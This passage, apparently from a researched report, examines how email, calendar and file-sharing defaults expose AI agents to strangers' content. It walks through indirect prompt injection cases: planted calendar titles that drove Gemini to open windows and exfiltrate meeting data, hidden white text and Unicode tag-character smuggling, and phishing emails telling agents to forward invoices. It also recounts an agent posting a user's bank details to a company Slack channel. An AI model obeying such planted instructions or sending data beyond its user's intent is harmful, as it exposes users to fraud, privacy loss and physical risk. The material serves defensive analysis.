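# Default settings in email, calendar, file-sharing and messaging products when AI agents do the reading

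## What defaults assume about the reader, and what an agent changes

A default is the setting a product uses until a user or an administrator changes it. In email, calendar, file-sharing and messaging products, defaults determine many things that people rarely think about, such as whether a stranger's invitation goes straight onto the calendar, whether one colleague or the whole company can open a new file, and whether an outsider can start a chat. Designers chose most of these settings with human readers in mind, but agents now do some of the reading. These are AI systems that read a person's data and can act for that person, for example by sending mail or editing a calendar.

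The vendor chooses the default setting, an administrator can often change it for a whole organisation, and each user can then change it within the administrator's limits. Anthropic's assistant Claude is a typical case. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before it sends an email from a connected Gmail account. On the company's business plans, the account owner decides whether members may let Claude send without asking. The vendor's choice matters most because few administrators or users ever change it.

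### Most people leave defaults alone

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out choice, where the option is preselected, with an opt-in choice, where people have to select it themselves. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. The results varied a lot, with 46 datasets showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no clear effect and two showing a negative effect. Defaults had a stronger effect in consumer decisions and when people took the preselected option as a recommendation or as the status quo. Both conditions fit the settings of an office product fairly well.

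The size of the average effect is open to dispute. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a different and much broader collection of studies on "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented. Correcting for unpublished null results cut their estimate for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12, and they called the evidence undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies in their own analysis and found that, if anything, the missing ones had larger effects, though they warned against relying on that result. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from 14 observations and with an interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

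Evidence from software is more relevant than any of these averages. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) offered one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days. Of those who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. Some of those who stayed had come to like it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that switching took almost no effort and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive, so a simpler settings menu would probably not have helped much. Google pays $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices.

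*Do users change their settings* (2011) describes an older and much rougher count, for which UIE asked Microsoft Word users to send in the file that stored their settings. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any setting. Automatic saving was off by default in that version of Word, so nearly all of them were working without it.

Because people tend to keep default settings, a vendor can protect them by choosing safer defaults. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* describes how the company turned on two-step verification, a second check after the password, for more than 150 million people who had not asked for it. Google reported that compromised accounts fell by 50% as a result.

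### The habits these products rely on

People give most messages little attention. Microsoft reported in 2025, from usage data, that the average worker receives 117 emails a day, skimming most of them in under a minute, and 153 Teams chat messages. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 16 billion emails among more than two million users and found that as people receive more emails in a day, they answer a smaller fraction of them.

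Mass mailings inside an organisation get even less attention. In *Learning to Ignore* (2020), university staff reported opening 58% of such mail and reading 28% in detail, while faculty reported opening 67% and reading 13% in detail. That study followed only nine recipients, but a later survey also suggests that people miss much of this mail. In *Organizational Bulk Email Systems* (2023), only 38% of participants said they had seen messages the organisation had actually sent, and 16% said they had seen messages the researchers had made up.

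People also judge senders at a glance, and often badly, so an agent does not have to judge them very well to match a human reader. Participants in *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) looked at four phishing emails and said 78 times that they trusted one because the sender seemed known or trustworthy. Many recognised the sender's name on one of the emails and so did not check the address. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) found that most participants gave the domain, the part of an address that identifies the organisation behind it, no more weight than the display name, which a sender can set to anything.

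Designers also take two ordinary habits for granted. People see only what the program shows on the screen, and they do not look for files nobody has told them about. A folder of salary spreadsheets can be open to a whole company for years without being noticed if no one has a reason to search for it. This inattention was never a security measure, but it has protected information that an agent without the same habits could read.

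### One email in five steps

In an invented example, an employee who uses an agent gets an email about a "revised invoice" from a company nobody has heard of. The email can pass through five steps, and different settings govern them.

| Step | What happens | Setting that governs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | The mail system accepts the email and files it in the mailbox | Spam filtering, and rules on who may contact the user |
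| Retrieval | The agent finds the email and puts it in front of the model | Whether the agent may use mail at all, and which folders and senders its search covers |
| Interpretation | The model works out what the text means and what to do next | No dependable one; the developer decides how to clean and label the text |
| Action | The agent sends, edits, shares or deletes something | Which tools the agent has, and whether it must ask first |
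| Route out | Private data leaves for someone who should not have it | Whether the agent can write to outside addresses, and whether the app fetches outside links and images unprompted |

Security researchers call the last step exfiltration. An attacker who wants private data needs all five steps to succeed, so a setting that blocks any one of them prevents the theft. An attacker who just wants to do damage, for example by deleting a meeting, needs only the first four.

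Delivery has been defended longer than any other step. *Our one-billion-email analysis will make you think differently about your inbox*, from the web host Hostinger, reports that 56.1% of the mail sent to Hostinger's customers was blocked before it reached them. Hostinger's filters look mainly for malware, phishing and fake senders. A polite message from a working address can contain an instruction for an agent in its third paragraph without looking like any of these.

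### Not every agent "reads everything"

Some agents use retrieval, which means they search a store of messages or files and give the matches to the model. Others read everything in a mailbox. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes agents that have their own email addresses and read whatever arrives there. Google's AI Inbox, announced in January 2026 in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, briefs users on their mail and picks out tasks without being asked.

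Many assistants work differently. Claude looks in a connected mailbox only when a request calls for it, and Anthropic says Claude retrieves the minimum it needs. Gmail can answer a question about old mail, such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year, by finding the relevant messages. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, has a single switch that controls whether it may use the user's work data, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*.

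To illustrate the difference, suppose 1,000 unsolicited messages get past one person's spam filter in a year.

- The person opens 200 of them and reads perhaps 50 with any care.
- An agent that lists every new item, in order to write a morning briefing, takes in all 1,000.
- An agent that searches takes in far fewer. Say its user asks it 60 questions in the year, each search returns ten messages, and one result in twenty comes from the unsolicited pile. Then at most 60 × 10 ÷ 20 = 30 of the 1,000 ever reach the model.

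The 200 is a plausible guess because MarketingProfs reported that people opened 22% of some five billion commercial emails in 2016, a count that included mail that never arrived. The other numbers are not based on data, and the last one would rise quickly if the user asked ten questions a day. Still, on these numbers the searching agent comes across less unsolicited mail than its user does.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 30 messages are the ones that best matched what the user asked, and a sender who can guess the question can word a message to match it. The agent also reads whatever text the product passes to it, including text the user would have skimmed past or could not have seen.

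### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Once the agent has found the invoice email, its text becomes part of the model's input. Microsoft calls this grounding. Copilot adds the content it has found to the user's prompt, then sends the combined prompt to the language model. The user's request and the stranger's email are then in one stream of text, usually along with the developer's rules.

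This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions, called planted instructions, in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that people had until then assumed an attacker would type to the model directly. They showed that an attacker could instead leave text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and they tried this on Bing's chat assistant and on applications they had built. These were all demonstrations, meaning attacks that researchers carry out on their own accounts or on accounts whose owners have consented.

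*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate uses a hidden line in their CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, but the model receives the line with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

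Older systems also mixed commands with data, and they have mostly solved the problem by separating the two. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could operate it by whistling the right tone. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases can similarly use parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, an attack that hides commands in the text entered into a form field. The database receives the command and the user's text separately and never treats the text as a command.

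Language models have no such second channel. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to read. Developers can put markers around a stranger's text, or train a model to give the user's words priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts markers and labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. David C goes further and thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. Testing is needed to find out how often a given model follows a planted instruction. But if the third step can always fail occasionally, protection depends more on the settings that govern the other four. David C accordingly advises developers to restrict what the system can do, using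 ordinary software rules that do not depend on the model's judgement.

### Strangers' content and the agent's own reach

An agent brings two hazards to an office product. The first is that strangers can send it content. Anyone with an email address can write to most people, and in many products an outsider can also send an invitation, share a file or start a chat. Outsiders could do this before agents existed, but a human recipient had to notice the item, open it and be deceived by it. An agent may read the item while doing another task.

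The other hazard, which needs no attacker, is that the agent can reach files its user would never have opened. Microsoft automatically creates and turns on a search index of each customer's text files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service. The index matches related words as well as exact ones, so a user can find a file without knowing its name. It returns only files the user already has permission to open, but this safeguard fails when permissions are too broad. Suppose a manager saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder open to all staff, and nobody found it for two years. An employee then asks the agent what is planned for the team next spring, and the answer draws on the list because the employee has permission to open it.

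An agent with broad access can also send information to the wrong place. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells an accident, involving no attacker, that happened to Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac set up a personal agent to report on his own bank accounts each month. It had read-only access to the accounts and instructions to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and largest expenses to a channel in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service, because that channel was called "Exec-team". The agent could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, and all his agents shared the same connections. The read-only setting prevented changes to the bank accounts but did not restrict where the agent could send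 the report. Mac then disconnected everything, including his calendars and payments.

Each hazard also makes the other worse. An agent that obeys a planted instruction acts with its user's permissions, so the attacker can use every file and channel the agent can reach, including those the user has forgotten.

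## Calendar invitations that appear before anyone accepts them

Most calendars show a meeting as soon as someone sends the invitation, before the recipient has accepted it or read the accompanying email. Google Calendar does this by default for invitations from anyone who has the recipient's address. Microsoft Outlook similarly adds new meeting requests to the calendar and marks them as tentative until the recipient answers.

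This suits an office, because a pending meeting that already fills its slot stops the recipient from booking something else and lets colleagues see that the hour is probably taken. It also helps people who have fallen behind on their email. Google had that group in mind when it added a stricter option, announced in *Prevent unwanted invitations from being added to your calendar* (2021). Users who kept events off their calendar until they had answered would get an email about every new invitation, even if the organiser had decided not to send one, so that they did not miss meetings.

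Under the default, an organiser can therefore put an event on another person's calendar without emailing them. A mail filter then has nothing to inspect.

### More choices, same default

By 2019 users were complaining that advertisements and scams kept appearing as events in Google Calendar. Spammers needed only a user's email address to add them. Over the next three years Google gave users better ways to refuse such events, but it left the default unchanged.

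9to5Google (2021) reported that until December 2021, Google Calendar users had three options. They could add every invitation automatically, do the same but get notifications only for those they had answered "yes" or "maybe", or see only the invitations they had answered. Google replaced these with two options: add events from everyone, or add them only after the user had responded by email. The stricter option was off by default, and administrators could not turn it on for users.

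That left no good option for people who work mostly with colleagues and occasionally with outsiders. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (July 2022) announced a third setting, "Only if the sender is known". A known sender is anyone in the user's organisation or contacts, or anyone the user has interacted with before. Invitations from known senders go straight onto the calendar, while others arrive by email and are added only once the user accepts. Administrators could now choose the default for their organisation, although each user could change it. Google's own default remained "From everyone".

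*Manage invitations in Calendar*, Google's help page for the setting, lists one drawback of choosing known senders: it might reveal to a sender that they are not in the user's contacts. The page also describes an exception to "From everyone" for mailing lists (Google Groups), whose members have to respond to the email before the event goes onto their calendars. So Google already holds back unanswered invitations in one case where a single message could add an event to hundreds of calendars.

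### What an invitation could make Gemini do

An unwanted calendar event used to do harm only if it fooled a person. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that one could also manipulate an AI assistant. The researchers sent invitations with instructions planted in the titles, then asked Google's assistant Gemini about the week's meetings. Gemini then deleted an appointment, turned on a boiler, opened the windows of a flat and streamed video from the user's phone, among other things. The researchers ran all of these demonstrations on their own accounts.

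They attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. These products divide the work between a main model, called the orchestrator, and agents for particular services such as Gmail, Calendar and Google Home.

1. The attacker sent an invitation with the planted instruction as its title, and the calendar added it.
2. The user asked Gemini what meetings were coming up.
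3. The orchestrator passed the question to the Calendar agent, which returned the list of events, including the planted title.
4. The title imitated the formatting that marks the end of a list of events, so the rest of it looked like a new instruction. That instruction was to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then open the windows.
5. The user thanked Gemini, and the orchestrator called the Google Home agent.

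Waiting for the user's next message got around one of Google's safeguards. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent directly. But the Calendar agent had to give the orchestrator its answer, which contained the planted title. When that message arrived, the orchestrator called the Home agent.

The user had little chance of noticing a planted event title, because the calendar display showed five events and folded the rest under "Show more", while Gemini read them all. A title in sixth place could therefore take effect without appearing on screen. Attackers can get a similar result in email by hiding text, but in this case the calendar's ordinary layout hid the title for them.

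The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes. They rated the risk of each, first as things stood and then assuming Google adopted a set of defences they proposed.

| Class | Scenario | Risk | Risk with proposed defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive replies | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
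| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| | Turning on a boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
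| | Stealing email details | Critical | Medium |
| | A self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |

Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation. Long-term memory poisoning changes what Gemini has saved about its user, so it also affects later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent the user called on does the harm, as when the Calendar agent deletes an event. Agent invocation brings in a different agent, as with the windows. App invocation, which worked only on Android, opens other apps on the phone, such as Zoom or a web browser.

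The researchers used two calendar invitations to steal the titles of a user's meetings. The first led Gemini to write a web address containing the names of the day's events, and the second led it to open that address when the user said thanks. This sent the titles of six meetings to the researchers' server. The researchers also stole the subject line of a private email by planting an instruction in the subject line of another email.

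### How far to trust the ratings

Each rating combines likelihood with impact. For likelihood, the researchers scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and took the average. By their description, a typical scenario scores 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise (a computing graduate), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation (less than a day) and 2 for the victim's part (asking an everyday question). The average is 2.5, and they counted 2.4 or higher as very likely. For impact, they took the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. They rated opening the windows as critical because someone could then photograph the resident at home.

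The paper's summary rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, but its individual ratings put ten of the 14, or 71%, in that range. More importantly, the text describes only 11 of the 14 as carried out. The other three are phishing and a worm, which the paper argues would be possible with the same techniques, and a memory attack taken from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The attacks worked on live products, but the paper doesn't report how often they succeeded.

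The ratings in the last column are also estimates, because the researchers scored the proposed defences without testing them. One defence has Gemini ask the user to confirm any action that involves outside content. Another limits how many tools it can use in one go. A third runs each request twice, with and without the outside content, and asks the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. The researchers judged that an attacker would need months of preparation, a cluster of specialised processors and detailed knowledge of the defences, which brings the average score down to 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17. Their band for "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would have raised six scenarios from medium back to high.

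All the ratings also assume that the invitation reaches the calendar, which the researchers accept depends on the user's setting. They give three reasons for thinking that this does not limit the attack much:

- Most users probably have the default.
- Some likely attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, are known senders already.
- Google's warning about revealing who is in the user's contacts may put people off the stricter option.

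The first and third reasons explain why so few people would choose the stricter option themselves, so they are arguments for changing the default. Only the second reason is a weakness in the option itself.

### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to develop fixes. Google widened the range of sensitive actions that Gemini asks the user to confirm, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences worked. Google called the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's own products.

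All of these fixes apply after delivery, so a stranger's event could still appear on the calendar, where Gemini could read it.

In the demonstrations, the attacks took effect only after the user asked Gemini a question. Nassi and colleagues expected later attacks to work without a question, against assistants that process new material as it arrives. An agent that writes a briefing from the calendar every morning would read the planted title without the user asking anything.

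### A new event as the way out

Blocking suspicious links helps because many thefts of this kind send the data out inside a web address. In January 2026 the security company Miggo demonstrated one that used a calendar event instead. An invitation contained a planted instruction. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it. An attacker who could see the new event could read the summary.

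In this attack, the agent leaks data through the calendar event it creates. People expect a calendar assistant to create events, so this looks much less suspicious than opening an unfamiliar web address, and a user who asked about Tuesday may not notice an extra entry on Thursday. A filter that looks for links to outside sites would not detect it. Asking the user to confirm would help, provided the request shows what the event contains and who will be able to see it, because a bare "Create this event?" would be easy to approve without thinking.

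### Criminals use the same default against people

The calendar attacks that security companies report from real traffic are aimed at people. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) describes findings from two email security companies, Check Point and Sublime Security. Check Point found large campaigns of fake meeting invitations that lead to imitation Microsoft sign-in pages, where victims enter their passwords. Some of the emails carry an .ics file, the standard format for calendar data. The file is valid and exploits no software flaw.

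Sublime reported an attack that used only free tools. The attacker used a Gmail account to send a Google Calendar invitation with a financial lure and a link to a web page. Google Calendar automatically rewrote the link to pass through google.com, which made it look more trustworthy. Victims who clicked through their browser's warnings got an installer that gave the attacker remote control of their computer.

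Calendars appeal to these attackers partly because the event may stay on the calendar after a security product quarantines the email. Jeon and Murphy, writing for Sublime, describe this problem in both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace and say it depends on the target's calendar settings. The victim later finds a meeting with no email to explain it and may click the link to see what they have forgotten. Zorz advises security teams to make sure that removing a malicious email also removes its event.

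The attacks are growing fast, though it is hard to say how fast. According to TechSpot's *PSA*, Sublime reported a rise of about 33,000% between May and September 2026, which would mean about 331 times as many attacks. Zorz cites Sublime figures showing that attacks rose 1,216% from July to August, and that the first half of September was 1,426% above the whole of August. Together, these figures imply about 201 times as many attacks in the first half of September as in all of July (13.16 × 15.26).

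To get from there to 331, attacks need to have grown by only about 65% between May and July. TechSpot reports that they doubled or tripled each month at first and then rose by more than 1,000% a month. But a single doubling before July would take the total to 402, so the published figures are not quite consistent. Neither article gives the number of attacks in May, so the percentage doesn't show how many attacks there were. A 331-fold rise would end at about 1,000 attacks if it started from three, and at about a million if it started from 3,000.

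Check Point's numbers are more useful because they are counts. It saw a few thousand of these emails a month in April, more than 118,000 in September, and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the rise from April to September was about 40-fold, far below 331. The daily rate in early October was about 13 times the rate in September.

Other reports also suggest that the problem is large and widespread. Sublime Security (2025) found nearly 22 times as many calendar attacks on its customers in the second half of 2025 as in the first. *Google varnar* (Regen, 2026) reported that Google warned in June 2026 about fake subscription renewals that appear among a user's meetings, with a link to click or a number to call. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign from the second quarter of 2026 that used calendar invitations as one stage in delivering malware.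 By October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Calendar Phishing Targets 40,000 Organizations* (2026), attackers had targeted more than 40,000 organisations with fake Microsoft 365 invitations.

The figures show that strangers can get events onto calendars in large numbers, at almost no cost, and sometimes after a mail filter has caught the email. They are not evidence that criminals are planting instructions for agents, or that any agent has followed one. The sign-in pages, payment demands and phone numbers in these invitations are aimed at people, but an attacker who wanted to reach agents could send the same kind of invitation with different text.

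Ordinary phishing could also become more effective when an agent summarises the day, because the agent might restate a fake renewal notice in its own words and leave out the odd address or clumsy layout that would have warned the user. Nassi and colleagues make the related point that people may trust a phishing link more when it comes from Gemini, Google's assistant. TechSpot passes on advice not to respond to suspicious invitations, even to decline them, because any response may tell the scammer that the account is active. An agent that declines every meeting its user does not recognise could therefore confirm the address each time.

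### The controls Google added in August 2026

For four years, administrators of Google Workspace could set only a default for this option. Users could override it, according to Google's help page for administrators. Even that control was apparently easy to miss. In March 2026, Weiner (2026), in *Calendar settings*, asked a forum of fellow administrators whether they could change the option for everyone. Phishing invitations kept appearing on users' calendars, and quite a few of those users would have needed help to change the setting themselves.

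On 14 August 2026 Google began rolling out a firmer control, summarised in thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*. Administrators can now decide which of the three options their users may choose, either for the whole organisation or for particular groups, so they can remove "From everyone". Until they do, it remains the default. People with personal Google accounts have no administrator, so they still have to find the setting themselves. Since so few people change defaults, events from strangers probably still appear automatically on most Google calendars.

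Brown University changed its users' default calendar setting to known senders and let individuals opt out. Users are as free to choose as before, so the change affects only those who never choose.

Google also introduced blocking in August. Google announced that when a user blocks someone in Calendar, the current event disappears and no new invitations arrive from that person. According to a Google help page, however, existing invitations stay on the calendar until the user deletes them. If they do stay, an agent can still read them. Android Authority reported that blocking applies across Google's products, but only to people with Google accounts, and users have to block anyone else in Gmail. According to thenote.app, administrators cannot control blocking.

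Blocking is a sensible way to stop invitations from a persistent acquaintance, but it can do little about a campaign that sends hundreds of thousands of them, because users can block a sender only after seeing something from them. If an agent reads the calendar before the user does, it may already have followed an instruction planted in an invitation.

### What the known-senders setting would stop

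Suppose an organisation does switch to known senders. The protection it gets depends on what its agents read.

The setting works well against strangers when an agent reads only the calendar. Outside software usually reads a Google calendar through Google's Calendar API, which leaves out hidden invitations unless the developer asks for them. But people who share their Google calendars can let others see all their invitations, including those from unknown senders that are not yet visible on the calendar. Google suggests this for people whose invitations someone else manages. An executive's secretary might therefore have an agent that can read strangers' invitations that the executive's own calendar does not show.

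An agent that reads the mailbox can still find the invitation, because it arrives as an email. Nassi and colleagues' attacks through email subject lines needed no calendar entry. The setting does help when the mail filter quarantines a stranger's invitation, because no second copy is left on the calendar for the agent to find. If the invitation gets through the filter, protection depends on how the agent treats mail from strangers.

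Known senders can be dangerous too. Everyone in the organisation counts as known, so a criminal who takes over one colleague's account can put events on everybody else's calendar. Outsiders can also become known, since Google's help page says that once the user has interacted with a sender, the calendar automatically adds that sender's future invitations. An agent that answers email could trigger this on its own by replying to a stranger's first message. If Google counts that reply as an interaction, the stranger's next invitation goes straight onto the calendar, even though the user may not have seen either message.

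The setting will also cause people who are behind on their email to miss some first meetings with new customers or job candidates, because these meetings appear on the calendar only after someone has opened the email and accepted. Calendars originally showed unanswered invitations to prevent this.

A calendar could avoid most of that drawback by marking the time of an unanswered invitation as provisionally busy and keeping the invitation's text away from agents until the user accepts. Holding a slot requires only the start and end times, and a planted instruction has to go in the free text, such as the title or description. Agents would still avoid double bookings, and strangers could still propose meetings, although they could also still fill someone's week with fake ones, as they can now.

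## Email text that people cannot see but agents can

An attacker can fit more text in an email than in a calendar event, and can also choose which parts of it appear on screen. Mail programs have no setting that limits an agent to the text its user can see, so the agent's developer decides how much of the hidden text reaches the model.

### How an email hides text

Most business and marketing email uses HTML, the language of web pages. Tags around the text specify its size, colour and position, and the recipient's mail program follows them when it displays the message. If the tags set a paragraph's text size to zero, or make it white on a white background, a person cannot see the text, but it is still in the message.

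Mail programs accept such formatting because honest senders use it. Many newsletters begin with a hidden line that appears only as a preview in the inbox list. Some emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers, and hide the one that does not fit. White text is normal on a dark button. A program that refused tiny or white text would break a lot of ordinary mail. When people did all the reading, a hidden paragraph could mislead only the spam filter.

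Attackers can also use characters that have no visible form. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has a block of 128 codes called Tags, which includes an invisible copy of every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. A capital A is U+0041, and its invisible copy is U+E0041. An attacker can make a sentence invisible by adding the same fixed number to each character's code, and subtracting that number turns it back into visible text.

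Unicode created the block of tag characters to mark a text's language and then abandoned the idea, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*. A later plan to build regional flags from these characters mostly failed too, though the flags of England, Scotland and Wales still depend on them. The Welsh flag consists of a black flag, the invisible letters "gbwls" and an invisible end mark. Outside these flags, programs are supposed to display nothing for tag characters. A commenter on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) thought displaying gibberish would be safer, because readers would at least see that something was there.

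A language model that receives an email's raw text processes the character codes rather than the displayed page, so it can read white text and invisible characters as easily as the rest.

### A false security warning from Gemini

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration of how hidden text in an email could affect Gemini when a user clicks Gmail's button to summarise the email. An unnamed researcher submitted the demonstration to 0din, a Mozilla programme managed by Marco Figueroa that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in AI systems.

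1. The attacker wrote a harmless-looking email and added an instruction to Gemini in white text of size zero.
2. The email had no links or attachments for a spam filter to inspect.
3. The recipient opened the email, saw only the harmless part and asked for a summary.
4. Gemini received the HTML with the instruction in it. It ended its summary with a warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised, and gave a phone number to call.

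Nothing in the visible email mentioned a password, so the warning seemed to come from Google. The attack relied on the user phoning the attacker after reading the false warning, so Gemini did not have to send, delete or open anything. 0din rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim had to ask for a summary and then believe it.

Figueroa thinks the trick worked partly because Gemini gave extra weight to an instruction labelled as coming from an administrator. That may be right, but the post does not test the same instruction without the label, and it gives no success rate for either version. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that its writer independently got the attack to work, with a version that made Gemini include links to active phishing sites.

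Other researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures. In response to the new one, Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack (TechBriefly, 2025).

### Google declined to act on invisible characters

Two months later the security company FireTail tested several assistants with text written in tag characters, a technique called ASCII smuggling. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail researcher vict0ni demonstrated it with a calendar invitation. The calendar displayed the title "Meeting", but Gemini also read the invisible rest of the title and told the user that the meeting was optional. The researcher could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser. In one test the invisible text named Barack Obama as the sender.

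FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025. Google replied that it would take no action, according to Cyber Security News, and FireTail then published its findings. Users who open the event see the true details, so the attack deceives only those who rely on Gemini to read their calendar. But Google offers Gemini for that purpose, and removing a fixed range of characters would take little work.

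Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude all passed FireTail's test, apparently because they removed the invisible characters. Microsoft had already heard about the problem. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* showed in 2024 that a planted instruction could make Copilot write private data into a link in invisible characters. The blog post lists advice given to Microsoft, including not to interpret or display tag characters at all.

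In January 2026 FireTail (2026) tried a related method, which hides an instruction behind an ordinary emoji. Fewer assistants fell for it.

| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Emoji, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Affected | Affected |
| Grok | Affected | Affected on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Affected | Not affected |
| ChatGPT | Not affected | Not affected |
| Claude | Not affected | Not affected |
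| Copilot | Not affected | – |
| Meta AI | – | Not affected |

These results apply to finished products, and the same model can behave differently inside someone else's software. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how Amp, Sourcegraph's programming agent, followed instructions written in tag characters until Sourcegraph fixed it. The post adds that many applications have this weakness when they use models that can read such text, such as Claude. Yet FireTail found that the Claude assistant was not affected. Most likely Anthropic's app removes the characters before the model receives them, although the two tests may have used different versions. A company that connects a model to its mailboxes through its own software therefore has to remove the characters itself.

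### Hidden instructions in real fraud

Criminals have also sent hidden instructions in real email. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more detailed finding that Barracuda published on 7 October 2026, about emails aimed at both a person and an AI assistant.

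The email that Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence, with the same address in the "From" and "To" fields. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, with the password in the email text, so the recipient could open it but a security scanner could not. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen passwords or malware. The hidden instruction was a backup in case the recipient ignored the email. It could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, giving the attacker a second chance to deceive the recipient.

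Barracuda found that attackers often hid such instructions in four ways:

- in HTML comments, which are notes in the code that mail programs never display
- in text that the formatting makes invisible
- in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits
- with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen

In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task for changing a supplier's payment details. The company did not say how widespread any of this was.

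*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, which was aimed at agents that can do more than summarise. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and posed as messages from the company's own chief executive or co-founder. They included an invoice for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity firm, a 10% discount that was about to expire and a made-up chain of earlier replies.

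The attacker hid the instruction twice, once as white text one pixel high inside a box with no height or width, and once in tag characters. The instruction was for an agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable mailbox at the victim's company.

The request was clever because it was so ordinary. The forwarded invoice would have reached accounts payable from the financial controller's real account, which is much more convincing than a stranger's. It would also have stayed inside the company, so a rule against emailing outside addresses would not have stopped it. But the attacker seems to have guessed the mailbox's name, and if the company had no such mailbox, the forwarded email would probably have bounced.

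Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent does not say that any of them forwarded the email.

No account of the Barracuda or Sublime campaigns describes a victim's agent obeying the instruction either. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) said in May that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that obeyed the invoice instruction would leave one forwarded email in the controller's sent folder, and an investigator would naturally assume that the controller had sent it.

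### Most hidden text is aimed at spam filters

The largest published count of invisible characters in email suggests that hidden instructions for agents are very rare. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Microsoft, 3 September 2026) reports the results of a search for such instructions in email protected by Microsoft Defender.

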